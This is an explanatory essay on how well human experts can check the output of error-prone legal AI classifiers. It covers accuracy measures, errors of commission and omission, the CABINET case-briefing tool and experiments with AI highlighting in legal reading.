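# Expert checking of imperfect AI output in legal tools

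## What legal classifiers do and how they go wrong

A good deal of legal software sorts sentences, case files or emails into categories, because lawyers and court staff have more pages than they can read closely. A program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories is called a classifier, and the category that a classifier or a person assigns to a text is its label. Classifiers make mistakes, in some legal tasks a great many, and the usual safeguard is to have a trained person check the output before anyone acts on it. How useful this check is depends on the task, the kind of mistake, and what information the person is shown.

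### Three sorting jobs

Some legal classifiers label the sentences of a court opinion. An opinion mixes the story of the dispute with the law and the judge's reasoning, so a reader who wants only the ruling has to search for it. *LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) sorts sentences from American opinions into facts, issues, rules, analysis, conclusions and a category for everything else. Its rules category includes holdings, the rulings a court reaches when it applies the law to particular facts. Law students do much the same sorting by hand when they write a case brief, a summary of an opinion under headings such as facts, issue, holding and reasoning.

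These categories are easy to confuse. If a sentence cites a precedent and then reasons from it, Wang and colleagues label it a rule, though a sensible reader might call it analysis. Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck (2026), in *It Depends on the Task*, found that the role of the text in Dutch decisions often changes from one sentence to the next, so a sentence's position is a poor guide to its label. One of their better classifiers mislabeled 502 of 1,502 test sentences, about a third. Some legal classification is easier. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), the best models got 3 of 273 documents wrong when naming the type of case each came from.

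Courts have a different use for such tools, which is to flag whether a case file meets a legal requirement. When a person sued over a debt never responds, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but only if the paperwork is in order. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool for the Los Angeles court that handles requests for these judgments. It checks a file of about 55 pages against seven requirements, marking each "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and citing the lines it relied on. One requirement is that the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment.

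In litigation, each side must hand over the documents the other side has requested. Lawyers call documents that fall within the request responsive, and they call the use of software to find them in a large collection technology-assisted review. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a trial of two commercial tools on 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. In a random sample of 1,000, an expert found only 73 responsive documents.

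### From text to a label

Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers on those examples come close to the human ones. Given a new sentence, the program computes a score for each category and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a sentence saying that a contract was void because nobody had signed it, the probabilities might be 0.55 for reasoning, 0.37 for holding and 0.08 for facts.

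The classifier produces only those three numbers, and the designer adds a rule that decides what the user sees. The simplest rule prints the most likely label, here "reasoning", however narrow its lead. A more cautious rule uses a threshold that a probability must pass before the tool does anything. If the threshold for printing a label is 0.9, the tool leaves this sentence unlabelled and a person has to deal with it.

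A threshold can also trigger a warning. *Toward an Intelligent Tutoring System for Argument Mining in Legal Texts* (Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues, 2022) proposes CABINET, a case-briefing tool in which a learner chooses the label and the software warns the learner only if it gives that label a very low probability. If the learner files the contract sentence under facts, a warning appears with a threshold of 0.1 but not with one of 0.05, and the learner may well take the lack of a warning for approval.

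Leaving doubtful items to a person can improve accuracy. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for every option and needs no training on the task. On six test sets, none of them legal, Jev was less accurate than the specialised method when it had to answer every item. When it could skip items it was unsure of, it matched the specialised method on three of the six sets, answering between 41% and 87% of the items in those three.

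### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier and an expert each label the same 100 sentences from an opinion. A confusion table compares their labels. The numbers here are invented.

| | Tool: facts | Tool: reasoning | Tool: holding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: facts** | 43 | 7 | 0 | 50 |
| **Expert: reasoning** | 11 | 28 | 1 | 40 |
| **Expert: holding** | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 55 | 40 | 5 | 100 |

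The tool and the expert agree along the diagonal, on 43 + 28 + 4 = 75 sentences, so the tool's accuracy is 75%.

Precision is the share of the items the tool put in a category that belong there. The tool labelled five sentences as holdings and four of them are, which gives a precision of 0.80. Recall is the share of the items belonging in a category that the tool found. There were ten holdings and it found four, so recall is 0.40. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean and runs from 0 to 1:

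F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / 1.20 = 0.53

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. A tool with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55.

By the same arithmetic the tool scores 0.82 on facts and 0.70 on reasoning. The average over all three categories, weighted by the number of sentences in each, is 0.74. That sounds respectable for a tool that misses six holdings out of ten, and the holding is often what the lawyer opened the case to find. Even if the tool never used the label "holding" at all, it would be right on at least 71 of the 100 sentences. (An unweighted average, known as macro-F1, gives small categories the same say as large ones. Here it is 0.68.)

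Real tools show the same pattern. One classifier that Wang and colleagues trained has a weighted F1 of 0.81, but it found only about 11 of the 34 rules and holdings, a recall of 0.32. This barely lowers the weighted F1 because 401 of the 647 test sentences were facts, which the classifier handles well.

Plain accuracy is even less informative when the thing to find is rare. In the Los Angeles study, one requirement was that the plaintiff document every sale of the debt since the original lender gave up on it. Only 6 of the 204 case reviews in the experiment involved a defect in this documentation. The tool that Worledge and colleagues built was 92% accurate on this requirement, while a tool that approved every file would have been 97% accurate without catching a single defect.

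Designers can usually trade precision against recall, most simply by moving the threshold. The generative tool in the opioid trial reached 88% recall, but only by counting documents it had graded "marginal", and its precision was 29%. In the expert's sample of 1,000 documents, that means selecting roughly 224 to find 64 of the 73 responsive ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the results will be used. Sheth and colleagues suggest that a summary of the facts needs recall, since a reader can skip some irrelevant material but cannot use a missing fact, while a search for the statutes that fit those facts needs precision. They did not test this on the tasks themselves.

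All of these scores treat the expert's label as correct, though experts can be wrong. In the opioid trial, the junior lawyers who did the first reading rejected 34% of the documents the expert called responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they called responsive. Wang and colleagues rechecked 4,042 human-labelled sentences and estimated that 19% of the labels were wrong. Some of a classifier's "errors" are therefore disagreements between reasonable readers, but probably not most of them. The two lawyers who made the Dutch labels agreed closely on a separate set of decisions, and the classifier still got a third of its sentences wrong.

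### Errors on the page and errors missing from it

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) divides the mistakes of legal AI into two kinds. One kind, the error of commission, is visible in the output, such as a wrong label or an invented citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from a federal court in Pennsylvania, where a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* under a database number that belongs to an unrelated case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Anyone who looks up the number will find the mistake.

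An error of omission occurs when the output lacks something it should include, so the reviewer sees no sign of it on the screen. A brief that leaves out the appellate ruling binding the court may still read well. Williams notes that the reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to spare them.

Errors of commission lower precision and errors of omission lower recall, at least for someone who reads one category at a time. In the invented example, a lawyer who opens the "holding" section of the brief sees five sentences and may notice that one is out of place. The six missing holdings are under other headings, and she will find them only if she reads those too. The problem is worse when the software discards text altogether. Sheth and colleagues tested a filter that separates relevant from irrelevant sentences, and it discarded about 110 of the 961 sentences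 that the lawyers had marked as relevant.

Psychologists also use "commission" and "omission" to describe the user's errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how cadets and members of the public use AI advice, a person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice and an error of omission by failing to act when the system gives no prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people working with older automated systems, such as those in aviation, have made both errors. The two usages are easy to confuse because the tool's error often leads to the user's, as when a tool invents a citation and a lawyer files it.

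### Generative models as classifiers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can also do this sorting if the user describes the categories in a prompt and asks for a label. Results vary widely. Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HKJudge*, used 26 categories for sentences in Hong Kong criminal judgments. Claude Opus 4, now an older model, labelled 77% of sentences correctly without training on the task, while the best of the smaller classifiers that the researchers had trained on it labelled 65% correctly. Šuppa and Kopčan found the reverse on Indian judgments, where a trained classifier had a macro-F1 of 77 out of 100, compared with 52 for Jev and 8 for a prompted language model. They suspect that prompts often fail because annotators follow conventions that label names don't reveal.

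The larger difference is that a classifier's possible errors are known in advance, while those of a model writing free text are not. A classifier with six labels can be wrong about a sentence in only five ways. A free-text answer may not even contain a usable label, as when one model tested by Wang and colleagues scored 5%, which they attributed partly to answers that their software could not parse. When a model writes legal prose, even a single citation can fail in five ways, according to Liu and colleagues: the case may not exist, its name may belong to a different citation, the page number may be wrong, the quotation may be altered, or the case may be real but not support the claim. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI agents, has 19 categories for errors of legal substance, covering mistakes as specific as citing the right article of a statute but the wrong paragraph.

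Designers can prevent some of these errors. In the Los Angeles tool, a language model first picks out quotations from the case file. Software then searches the file for each quotation and drops any it cannot find. The model writes its explanation and chooses between "Satisfied" and "Not Satisfied" only after this check. The check should remove invented quotations, though the model can still misinterpret genuine ones.

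### Who looks at the output

Human review can take at least three forms. In the closest form of review, a person approves each output. In the Los Angeles study, the reviewer decides every requirement, whatever the tool recommends. In document review, junior lawyers may read each document the software selects and pass on only those they judge responsive. They can remove documents the software wrongly selected, but they can't recover responsive documents it missed, and they may wrongly reject others. Cormack and Grossman calculate that review by the junior lawyers would have lowered the generative tool's recall from 88% to about 60%, measured against the expert's labels.

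Alternatively, the tool decides and a person checks a sample. The expert's 1,000 documents in the opioid trial are such a sample. They were drawn at random from the whole collection, so they included documents the tool had rejected and could reveal responsive ones it had missed. But checking a sample only measures the tool's errors and doesn't correct those outside the sample. The measurement is also rough. It rests on 73 responsive documents, so the tool's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%.

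No rule recommends the loosest arrangement, in which a person only signs the result. Under New York's model court rule, a signature certifies careful review of an AI-assisted filing. But the signature is the same whether or not the review happened, and Williams points out that it doesn't show how well the review worked. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently.

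An error rate therefore means little unless we know which of these arrangements the tool is used in. Westermann and colleagues expect users of CABINET to correct about a quarter of its labels, which they consider acceptable for a proficient user. When is a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time good enough for a professional?

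## The argument that an expert can absorb a classifier's errors

Westermann and colleagues answer this question for CABINET (Case Brief Interactive Environment). American law schools use case briefs to teach students how to read an opinion, but many professors never collect the briefs, so students don't find out what they got wrong. After a few weeks, most students stop writing full briefs and instead colour-code sentences or make notes in the margin. CABINET would give beginners the missing feedback and take over part of the work once they had become good at briefing.

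The screen shows the opinion on the left and the brief on the right. The brief has six headings: facts, issue, holding, procedural history, reasoning and rule. An advanced user finds the important sentences in the opinion on her own. Each time she selects one, a classifier proposes a heading, and she confirms or changes it. The software links every sentence in the brief to its place in the opinion.

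Westermann and colleagues give two reasons why this user can work with a classifier that is often wrong. She is proficient, so she can recognise a bad label and fix it. She also chose the sentence herself and sees the proposal immediately, while the sentence is still fresh in her mind. They conclude that checking the proposals, and correcting about a quarter of them, is "far more efficient" than labelling every sentence by hand. CABINET doesn't propose labels to less skilled users.

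The argument is that even a mediocre classifier is useful to a certain kind of user working in a certain way. Whether that is true depends partly on the classifier and partly on the user, and Westermann and colleagues tested only the classifier.

### The labelling experiment

To find out how often the proposals would be wrong, Westermann and colleagues downloaded 715 case briefs from a public website that has since gone offline. The briefs had more than 100 section names, so the researchers mapped variants such as "Legal Issue" and "Issues" onto the six headings. They then split the text into 9,924 sentences, about 14 per brief, and treated the heading the brief's writer had put each sentence under as its correct label.

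They used 70% of the briefs to train the classifier, 15% to choose its best version and 15% to test it. They kept all the sentences of a brief in the same group. If they had split by sentence instead, the classifier could have recognised names and events in the test sentences from other sentences of the same brief in its training data, which would have inflated its score.

The classifier was a small version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. It had 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Westermann and colleagues chose it because it performs well and is simple to train, and they noted that newer models might do better. They compared it with a baseline that guesses labels at random, in proportion to how common each label is.

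| Heading | Test sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 653 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Issue | 134 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Holding | 136 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Procedural history | 118 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning | 272 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Rule | 127 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| **Weighted average** | **1,440** | **0.76** | **0.73** | **0.74** | **0.27** |

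RoBERTa's weighted F1 of 0.74 is far above the baseline's 0.27, but random guessing is easy to beat. A program that labeled every sentence "facts" would have been right 45% of the time. RoBERTa was right on 1,055 of the 1,440 test sentences, or 73%. The user would have to correct the other 27%, slightly more than the "about 25%" in the argument, or just under four labels in a typical brief of 14 sentences.

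Some parts of the brief would need more correction than others. RoBERTa was right about 122 of the 127 sentences it labelled "issue", but only 72 of the 172 it labelled "holding", and 46 of the sentences it wrongly labelled "holding" were reasoning. It also missed 64 of the 136 true holdings, labelling 36 of them as reasoning. A user could accept the proposed issues almost without checking, but she would have to check every proposed holding, because more than half of them are wrong.

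Westermann and colleagues suggest that holdings may be hard to classify because the category is too small to learn, or because its sentences have too little in common. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the test set has almost the same number of issues as holdings and RoBERTa identified the issues easily. Issues often have a recognizable form, such as a question or a clause beginning with "whether", but holdings don't. "The contract is void because nobody had signed it" gives both the ruling and the ground for it. A lawyer would want to read the surrounding sentences before classifying it, but RoBERTa processed each sentence separately.

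The scores may also not carry over to the tool. The test sentences came from finished briefs, whose writers may have shortened or reworded what the court said. A CABINET user selects sentences from the court's opinion, and the experiment included no opinions.

### Accuracy since 2022

RoBERTa's scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test to CABINET's set-up, because in both cases people had already picked out the passages. Two law students marked passages in 42 federal tax opinions on corporate reorganisations, and a law professor settled the final version. Each of the 718 passages is labelled as rule, analysis, conclusion, background facts or procedural history.

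GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, reached a macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category) of 0.79 on these passages without training on the task. RoBERTa reached 0.69 in the CABINET experiment, but the texts and categories differ, so the gap is only a rough sign of progress. On the same passages as GPT-5.4, a classifier built on LegalBERT, an older model trained on legal documents, reached 0.71, even though Brena and colleagues trained it on the other opinions in the set. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the newer and much larger model.

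Part of that gain depends on context. When GPT-5.4 was given only the passage, its macro-F1 fell to 0.75, and its F1 on background facts fell from 0.81 to 0.70. In 2022, CABINET's user had an advantage over the classifier because she had the whole opinion, while the classifier was given a single sentence. A tool built today can also process the whole opinion, so its remaining errors may be ones that context doesn't easily settle.

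Performance was still weakest on conclusions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.67 on them and LegalBERT 0.45, which is close to RoBERTa's 0.47 on holdings. Brena and colleagues define a conclusion as the final outcome of a line of argument, so it differs from analysis mainly in that it comes last. When they merged the two labels, GPT-5.4's macro-F1 rose to 0.84. A designer could merge them too and advertise the higher score, but the brief would no longer identify the ruling.

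Experts seem to find conclusions easier to identify than the models do. On ten opinions that two law students marked independently, their agreement was 0.72 for conclusions, 0.61 for rules and 0.57 for analysis, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Disagreements about where a passage begins and ends also lower the score. This is mildly encouraging for human checking, because a person who looks at a mislabelled conclusion can probably tell that something is wrong. It is less encouraging when the checker has to tell rules from analysis, because Brena and colleagues found that the classifiers confused these two most often, and trained people disagree about them as well.

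Classifiers score lower when nobody has picked out the relevant text beforehand. The best macro-F1 for Sheth and colleagues' Dutch classifiers was 0.78 with irrelevant sentences already removed and 0.68 with them left in. When one classifier chose among all five labels at once, three fifths of its errors concerned relevance. It either discarded a sentence that the lawyers had labelled or gave a role to one they had left out. Neither adding information from section headings nor using a confidence threshold helped with this.

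The Dutch results also show how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the way a category is defined. After the irrelevant sentences were removed, the court's decision was the easiest label, with an F1 of 0.92, although it made up only 3% of all the sentences. The Dutch label covers the court's final ruling, which usually has its own section, whereas an American holding can appear anywhere in the opinion. The hardest Dutch label was the parties' submissions and procedural steps, on which no classifier scored above 0.63. Sheth and colleagues say this category still needs human review.

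| Study | Texts | Labels | Irrelevant text removed first? | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westermann and colleagues | American case briefs | 6 | Yes | 0.69 |
| Brena and colleagues | American tax opinions | 5 | Yes | 0.79 |
| Sheth and colleagues | Dutch decisions | 4 | Yes | 0.78 |
| Sheth and colleagues | Dutch decisions | 5 | No | 0.68 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Hong Kong criminal judgments | 26 | No | 0.72 |

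Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the Hong Kong score, which is impressive for a task with 26 labels. The smaller trained classifiers scored about 0.62. Xuan and colleagues write that every model still fell noticeably short of the expert annotators, but the annotators also had trouble with some labels. In one judgment, a lawyer accepted that the defendant had caused someone to lose property but had kept none of it. That could be an admission on the defendant's behalf or only an assertion, and the answer can depend on whether the lawyer had authority to bind the defendant. The annotators took cases like this to senior colleagues.

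A correct label can also give a lawyer very little information. In *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions*, Habernal, Faber and colleagues (2023) complain that computer scientists usually divide legal arguments into premises and claims, whereas lawyers want to know what type of argument a court is using. They distinguish 16 types for the European Court of Human Rights. One type relies on a treaty's wording and another on its purpose, but CABINET would presumably label both "reasoning".

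Classifiers have clearly improved since 2022, but even GPT-5.4 does worst on the part of an opinion that lawyers most want to find. Lawyers still need to check the output, so Westermann and colleagues' argument for expert checking is as relevant now as when they made it.

### Five premises

Westermann and colleagues make their case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

1. The user chooses the right input.
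2. Checking a label costs less than assigning one.
3. The user notices when a label is wrong.
4. The user has the skill that the design assumes.
5. An error that slips through does limited harm.

Westermann and colleagues state two reasons, the user's proficiency and her choice of the sentence. The premise about effort comes from their claim of efficiency. The other two premises are less explicit. Westermann and colleagues say that the user is in a good position to verify the labels, which helps only if she does verify them. They also call a certain amount of error tolerable, which must include some errors that stay in the brief, since no reviewer catches everything.

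Each premise adds something to the argument that the other four don't, as an invented case shows. A lawyer is briefing an appellate opinion that declares a lease void because nobody signed it. In each version below, one premise fails and the other four hold.

Checking the labels won't correct a poor selection of sentences. Near the end of the opinion, the court adds that its ruling applies only to leases longer than a year. The lawyer overlooks this sentence. She checks every label, and each sentence she selected ends up under the right heading, but her brief still overstates the ruling. The classifier can't catch the omission because it labels only the sentences she selects. If she selects a sentence that doesn't belong in a brief, the classifier will still put it under one of the six headings, because it has no label for "none of these". The experiment could not reveal either problem because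 it used only passages that people had already chosen for their briefs, which Westermann and colleagues list as a limitation.

**Checking can take as much work as labeling.** This time the lawyer selects the right sentences and catches every error. But to decide whether a sentence is the holding, she has to reread the page around it, as she would have done to label it herself. Unlike in the other failures, her brief is correct, but the tool has saved her no work, so she had no reason to use it.

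This failure is also more likely than it may seem, because a lawyer usually selects a sentence for a reason, often that it states the holding, the rule, or a key fact. In that case she knows the label before the classifier proposes one, and the proposal saves her only a click. Westermann and colleagues argue that choosing the sentence herself makes her checking more reliable, but it also leaves the classifier with less to contribute.

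**Errors that go unnoticed.** Suppose the lawyer could judge each label in a few seconds, but it is her ninth brief of the afternoon and she confirms the labels without really reading them. The classifier has put the court's ruling under "reasoning", where it looks plausible, and she leaves it there. The number of errors that remain depends on her detection rate, the share of the tool's wrong labels that she notices and corrects. Even a proficient lawyer can miss errors she is able to recognize. If 27% of the labels are wrong and she catches half of those, more than 13% of the labels in her finished brief are wrong, or about two in every brief.

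Suppose the user is a first-year student whose professor has marked the right sentences. She checks every label carefully and notices each one that doesn't fit. But she can't reliably tell a rule from a holding, so when the classifier files a holding under "reasoning", she moves it to "rule". She may also "correct" labels that were right. The error rate that matters is the residual error, which is what remains after review, including any mistakes the reviewer adds. For this student, it could be higher than the classifier's own error rate. CABINET is supposed to keep her out of this mode until she is ready, but Westermann and colleagues leave open how the software would assess a user's skill.

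**Harm that spreads.** Finally, suppose a skilled, attentive lawyer catches nineteen errors out of twenty, and the one she misses puts a sentence of the court's reasoning under "holding". If the brief is for her own use, the mistake does little harm, because the sentence is linked to its place in the opinion and she will probably notice the mistake when she comes to rely on it. But if her firm's software copies everything under "holding" into a database, and colleagues cite the entries without opening the opinion, the mistake can end up in many court filings. In other settings, a single error is serious from the start. For example, a clerk who overlooks a defect in a default judgment file may leave someone owing money on a debt that was too old to sue over.

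The premises about noticing errors and about limited harm can partly compensate for each other. If a mislabelled sentence only confuses a student for ten seconds, she can miss many of them without much harm. But a detection rate of 95% may be too low if a missed error could lose a client the case. The acceptable number of uncorrected errors therefore depends on what the brief is for. Westermann and colleagues don't say how many they would accept, so their argument doesn't establish when the tool would be too unreliable to use.

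Skill is harder to replace. It helps the user choose the right sentences, judge a label quickly and recognise an error, so if designers overestimate the user's skill, several of these steps will probably fail together. In the lease example, the failures are separate only because someone else chose the student's sentences for her.

### The missing user study

No user took part in the 2022 experiment. Westermann and colleagues name this as their most important limitation, mainly because it leaves open whether students would learn more. It also leaves the claim about professionals untested. The argument that correcting a quarter of the labels beats labelling by hand may well be a good one, but the study did not observe anyone doing either task.

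A little algebra shows what a test would have to measure. Let m be the average time it takes to label a sentence by hand, c the time it takes to check a proposed label, r the extra time it takes to replace a wrong one, and e the share of proposals that are wrong. The tool saves time if

c + e × r < m

The experiment measured e as 0.27 but did not measure c, r or m. If replacing a wrong label takes as long as labelling the sentence from scratch, then r equals m and the condition becomes c < 0.73 × m. A user who needs ten seconds to label a sentence would have to check a proposal in less than 7.3 seconds.

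That is probably easy for many sentences, but it looks harder for the ones that matter most. RoBERTa was wrong 58% of the time when it proposed "holding", so by the same reasoning the user would have to check each of those proposals in less than 4.2 seconds to save time. Those are also the proposals that most deserve a second look at the opinion.

A better classifier would relax the condition only modestly. If only 15% of the proposals were wrong, the limit would rise from 7.3 to 8.5 seconds, and a user who takes nine seconds to check a label would still lose time. For a tool like CABINET, how well the interface supports checking may therefore matter as much as several years of progress in classification.

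The formula also assumes that the user catches every error. A user who confirms each proposal in one second will appear to save a lot of time, but she will leave every wrong label, 27% of the total, in the brief. A fair test therefore has to record both time and remaining errors. The simplest version would give one group of lawyers the proposed labels, have another group label the same sentences by hand, and compare the two groups on both measures. The sentences should come from opinions, and the lawyers should select them themselves, since that selection is half of the argument.

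The newer labelling studies don't fill this gap, because they also score classifiers without a user. Sheth and colleagues make a similar assumption. They recommend that a tool that prepares texts for human annotators mark too much rather than too little, reasoning that removing a wrong mark "presumably" takes less effort than adding a missing one.

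## What the expert's choice of input contributes

Westermann and colleagues divide the briefing of a case into finding the passages that matter and deciding which heading each one belongs under. In CABINET, the advanced user finds the passages, so the premise that she chooses the right input means that she is good at finding the ones that matter.

The expert chooses the input, so the classifier does not have to determine what is relevant. When Sheth and colleagues had one classifier both select the relevant input and classify it, most of the errors came from the selection.

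The expert's choice also keeps the input close to RoBERTa's training data, which came from finished briefs. AI systems generally do worse on material unlike their training data, as Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*. A proficient user's selections don't perfectly match the sentences in a brief, but they should resemble them more than a random page of the opinion does.

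Finally, the user has read the sentence before she sees the tool's label for it. If she picked the sentence because it states the ruling and the tool labels it "reasoning", the label conflicts with what she already believes. Someone who receives a finished brief has no such belief to check it against.

Expertise also does not guarantee a complete selection. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, interviewed 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years in the profession. Fifteen said they often or very often rely on skimming when they read long documents. The five Chinese practitioners in Guan, Zou and colleagues (2025), *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research*, also read selectively when they search for precedents. They judge a case by its title, jump to the court's opinion, and turn to the facts if the opinion looks relevant.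 This is a sensible way to get through many cases, but the reader can miss a qualification in an unexpected place.

### Two lawyers and one limiting sentence

In the invented opinion discussed earlier, the court voids an unsigned lease but limits the ruling to leases longer than a year. A complete brief in this example needs 14 sentences, including the one that states the limit.

Lawyer A selects all 14 sentences. The classifier mislabels the limiting sentence as "facts", and she doesn't notice. Lawyer B overlooks the limiting sentence and selects the other 13, all of which the classifier labels correctly. Label accuracy is 93% for A's brief and 100% for B's.

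Now a client asks about an unsigned lease of six months. A's brief contains the answer in the wrong place. A colleague who opens only the "holding" section will miss it, but anyone who reads the whole brief will find it and can move it. B's brief implies that the lease is void, and nothing on the screen suggests otherwise. CABINET's links to the opinion don't help, because a sentence B never selected has no link. She would have to reread the opinion to find her mistake.

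A better score would count the needed sentences that end up under the right heading:

share correctly placed = s × a

Here, s is the share of the needed sentences that the user selects, and a is the share of those that have the right label after checking. Both briefs score 13/14, or 93%. Checking labels can raise A's score to 100%, but it can't raise B's, because checking only affects a. If a user selects 11 of the 14 sentences, her brief can't score above 79%, even with a perfect classifier.

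### When the software marks the passages

Westermann and colleagues propose that CABINET also help experts find relevant passages. The software would subtly colour passages in the opinion. The colour would show the predicted heading, and its intensity would show the software's confidence that the passage matters. They acknowledge that these predictions aren't very reliable and intend the colours only to support the expert's reading. They didn't test this feature.

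Colouring the limiting sentence gives Lawyer B a second chance to notice it, but if the software leaves it plain, she may skim past it to the next coloured passage. She also can't tell whether a plain sentence is unimportant or the software missed it. Her choice of input now depends partly on the software, so it protects less against the software's mistakes.

Swoopes and colleagues showed 22 lawyers a tool that keeps every word of a document but prints the less important ones in grey. Nine of them feared missing details such as an "at least" or the difference between "must" and "may". One wouldn't use the tool for a first reading of anything, while another liked it because it would replace the first reading.

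These are reactions to a demonstration, which used research papers on computing rather than legal documents. They don't show how often lawyers would miss something.

### The highlighting experiment

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested highlighting on 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents plaintiffs file to start a lawsuit. The cases concerned workplace race discrimination, fraud in a property company and debt collection.

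The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups, which received highlighting, a one-sentence summary, both, or neither. Thomson Reuters supplied the model, which it had built to write the summaries. The highlighting was a by-product, with darker shades of blue marking the words that had influenced the summary more.

Students with highlighting alone took 941 seconds on average, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by those without AI. Summaries alone saved no measurable time. Students with both were faster than those without AI. They seemed slower than those with highlighting alone, but the evidence for this difference is weaker.

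Nielsen and colleagues also measured quality in several ways, because speed would mean little if the students had become careless. They detected no difference between the groups on any measure, but some measures were better able to reveal a missed passage than others.

| Measure | Could it reveal a missed passage? |
|---|---|
| Answers to 20 multiple-choice questions about the text | Yes, if a question concerned that passage |
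| Rating of whether the plaintiff should win | Only if the passage would have changed the rating |
| Length, reading level and borrowed wording of a written explanation | Hardly, since these don't measure its legal content |
| Whether the student scrolled to the end | No, since a student can scroll past a passage without reading it |

The multiple-choice questions are the best evidence. Research assistants who didn't know about the AI wrote them, and the answers were spread throughout the complaints. Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the groups. The equivalence test could rule out a difference of about 7 percentage points or more between the highest and lowest groups, or between one and two questions out of 20, but a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed.

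The larger problem is that the students could see the questions beside the complaint the whole time. A student who has to find the state in which a company is organised knows what to look for and can keep searching until she finds it. Nobody had asked Lawyer B whether the ruling had limits. The experiment therefore shows that highlighting speeds up the search for known information, but it provides little evidence on whether readers overlook things nobody told them to look for.

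The researchers also chose complaints on which the model did well. Two lawyers had rated the summaries of 100 complaints, and the experiment drew on the 58 whose summaries both considered ready to publish. Nobody rated the highlighting. The researchers excluded complaints that were too long for the model, because the highlighting would have stopped partway through. In practice, a reader might assume the unhighlighted pages at the end of such a document are unimportant.

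Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues looked more directly at attention in a companion paper, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (2023). They compared students who had only a summary with those who had a summary and highlighting. Every second, software recorded which lines were on the screen. Highlighting didn't detectably change the share of time that each part of a complaint was visible.

This is mildly reassuring, but a screen shows many lines at once, and the software couldn't detect which ones a student was reading. A student could have read the blue words and skipped the plain ones beside them. The comparison also left out the students who had only highlighting, and they had saved the most time.

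Other results on highlighting are mixed. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees checked summaries from the same model. Highlighting words that had influenced the summary cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, while highlighting words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. The benefit seems to depend on what the software highlights and what the reader is trying to do.

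A different reading aid produced a similar pattern among people without legal training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentLens*, gave 16 readers a tool that organises a Chinese judgment and links its explanations to the original passages. The readers worked faster than with a PDF and felt they understood the decision better, but their comprehension scores didn't reliably differ. A reader's sense of having understood a judgment is therefore weak evidence that she has found everything important in it.

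### How much of the selection users want to keep

Lawyers seem to want help finding material but still want to choose it themselves. Two of the practitioners whom Guan and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to suggest search terms but preferred to run the searches themselves. Such suggestions could prevent omissions, because a lawyer who thinks of only one term will miss cases that use another, however carefully she reads the results. One lawyer had to search separately for "year-end bonus" and "annual performance bonus" because courts use both terms for what she considered the same issue.

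Participants in the study by Swoopes and colleagues had similar preferences. Seven wanted to adjust what the tool emphasised, for example by limiting the emphasis to a contract's negotiable clauses. Among those who compared the tool with AI summaries, ten preferred the tool and four preferred summaries. Several liked being able to check the grey text, whereas a summary does not show what it has left out.

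*TractorBeam* (Gururaja, Martelaro and Strubell, 2026) describes a tool that gives readers more control. The tool, which isn't specific to law, lets a reader define her own categories and mark examples in a document. A language model then suggests further highlights, which she can accept or reject. She can easily reject a bad highlight because it is on the page, but she still has to find any passage that both she and the model missed.

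Another approach is to have people finish their selection before they see any AI output. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about Canadian case law, annotators searched for relevant cases themselves. Legal experts had told the researchers that this was the hardest part of legal research. Once an annotator generated an AI answer, the software locked her list of cases so that the answer couldn't influence it. The lock also prevented her from adding a case that the answer brought to her attention.

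Comparing the model's output with the expert's own work afterwards avoids this drawback. In *Automate or Assist?* (2024), experienced death-penalty lawyers searched the trial transcripts of women facing execution for gender-biased language. They annotated the text by hand, and the team then trained models and compared their output with the lawyers' annotations. The lawyers found the models most useful for reflecting on their own biases and agreeing on annotation rules, rather than saving time.

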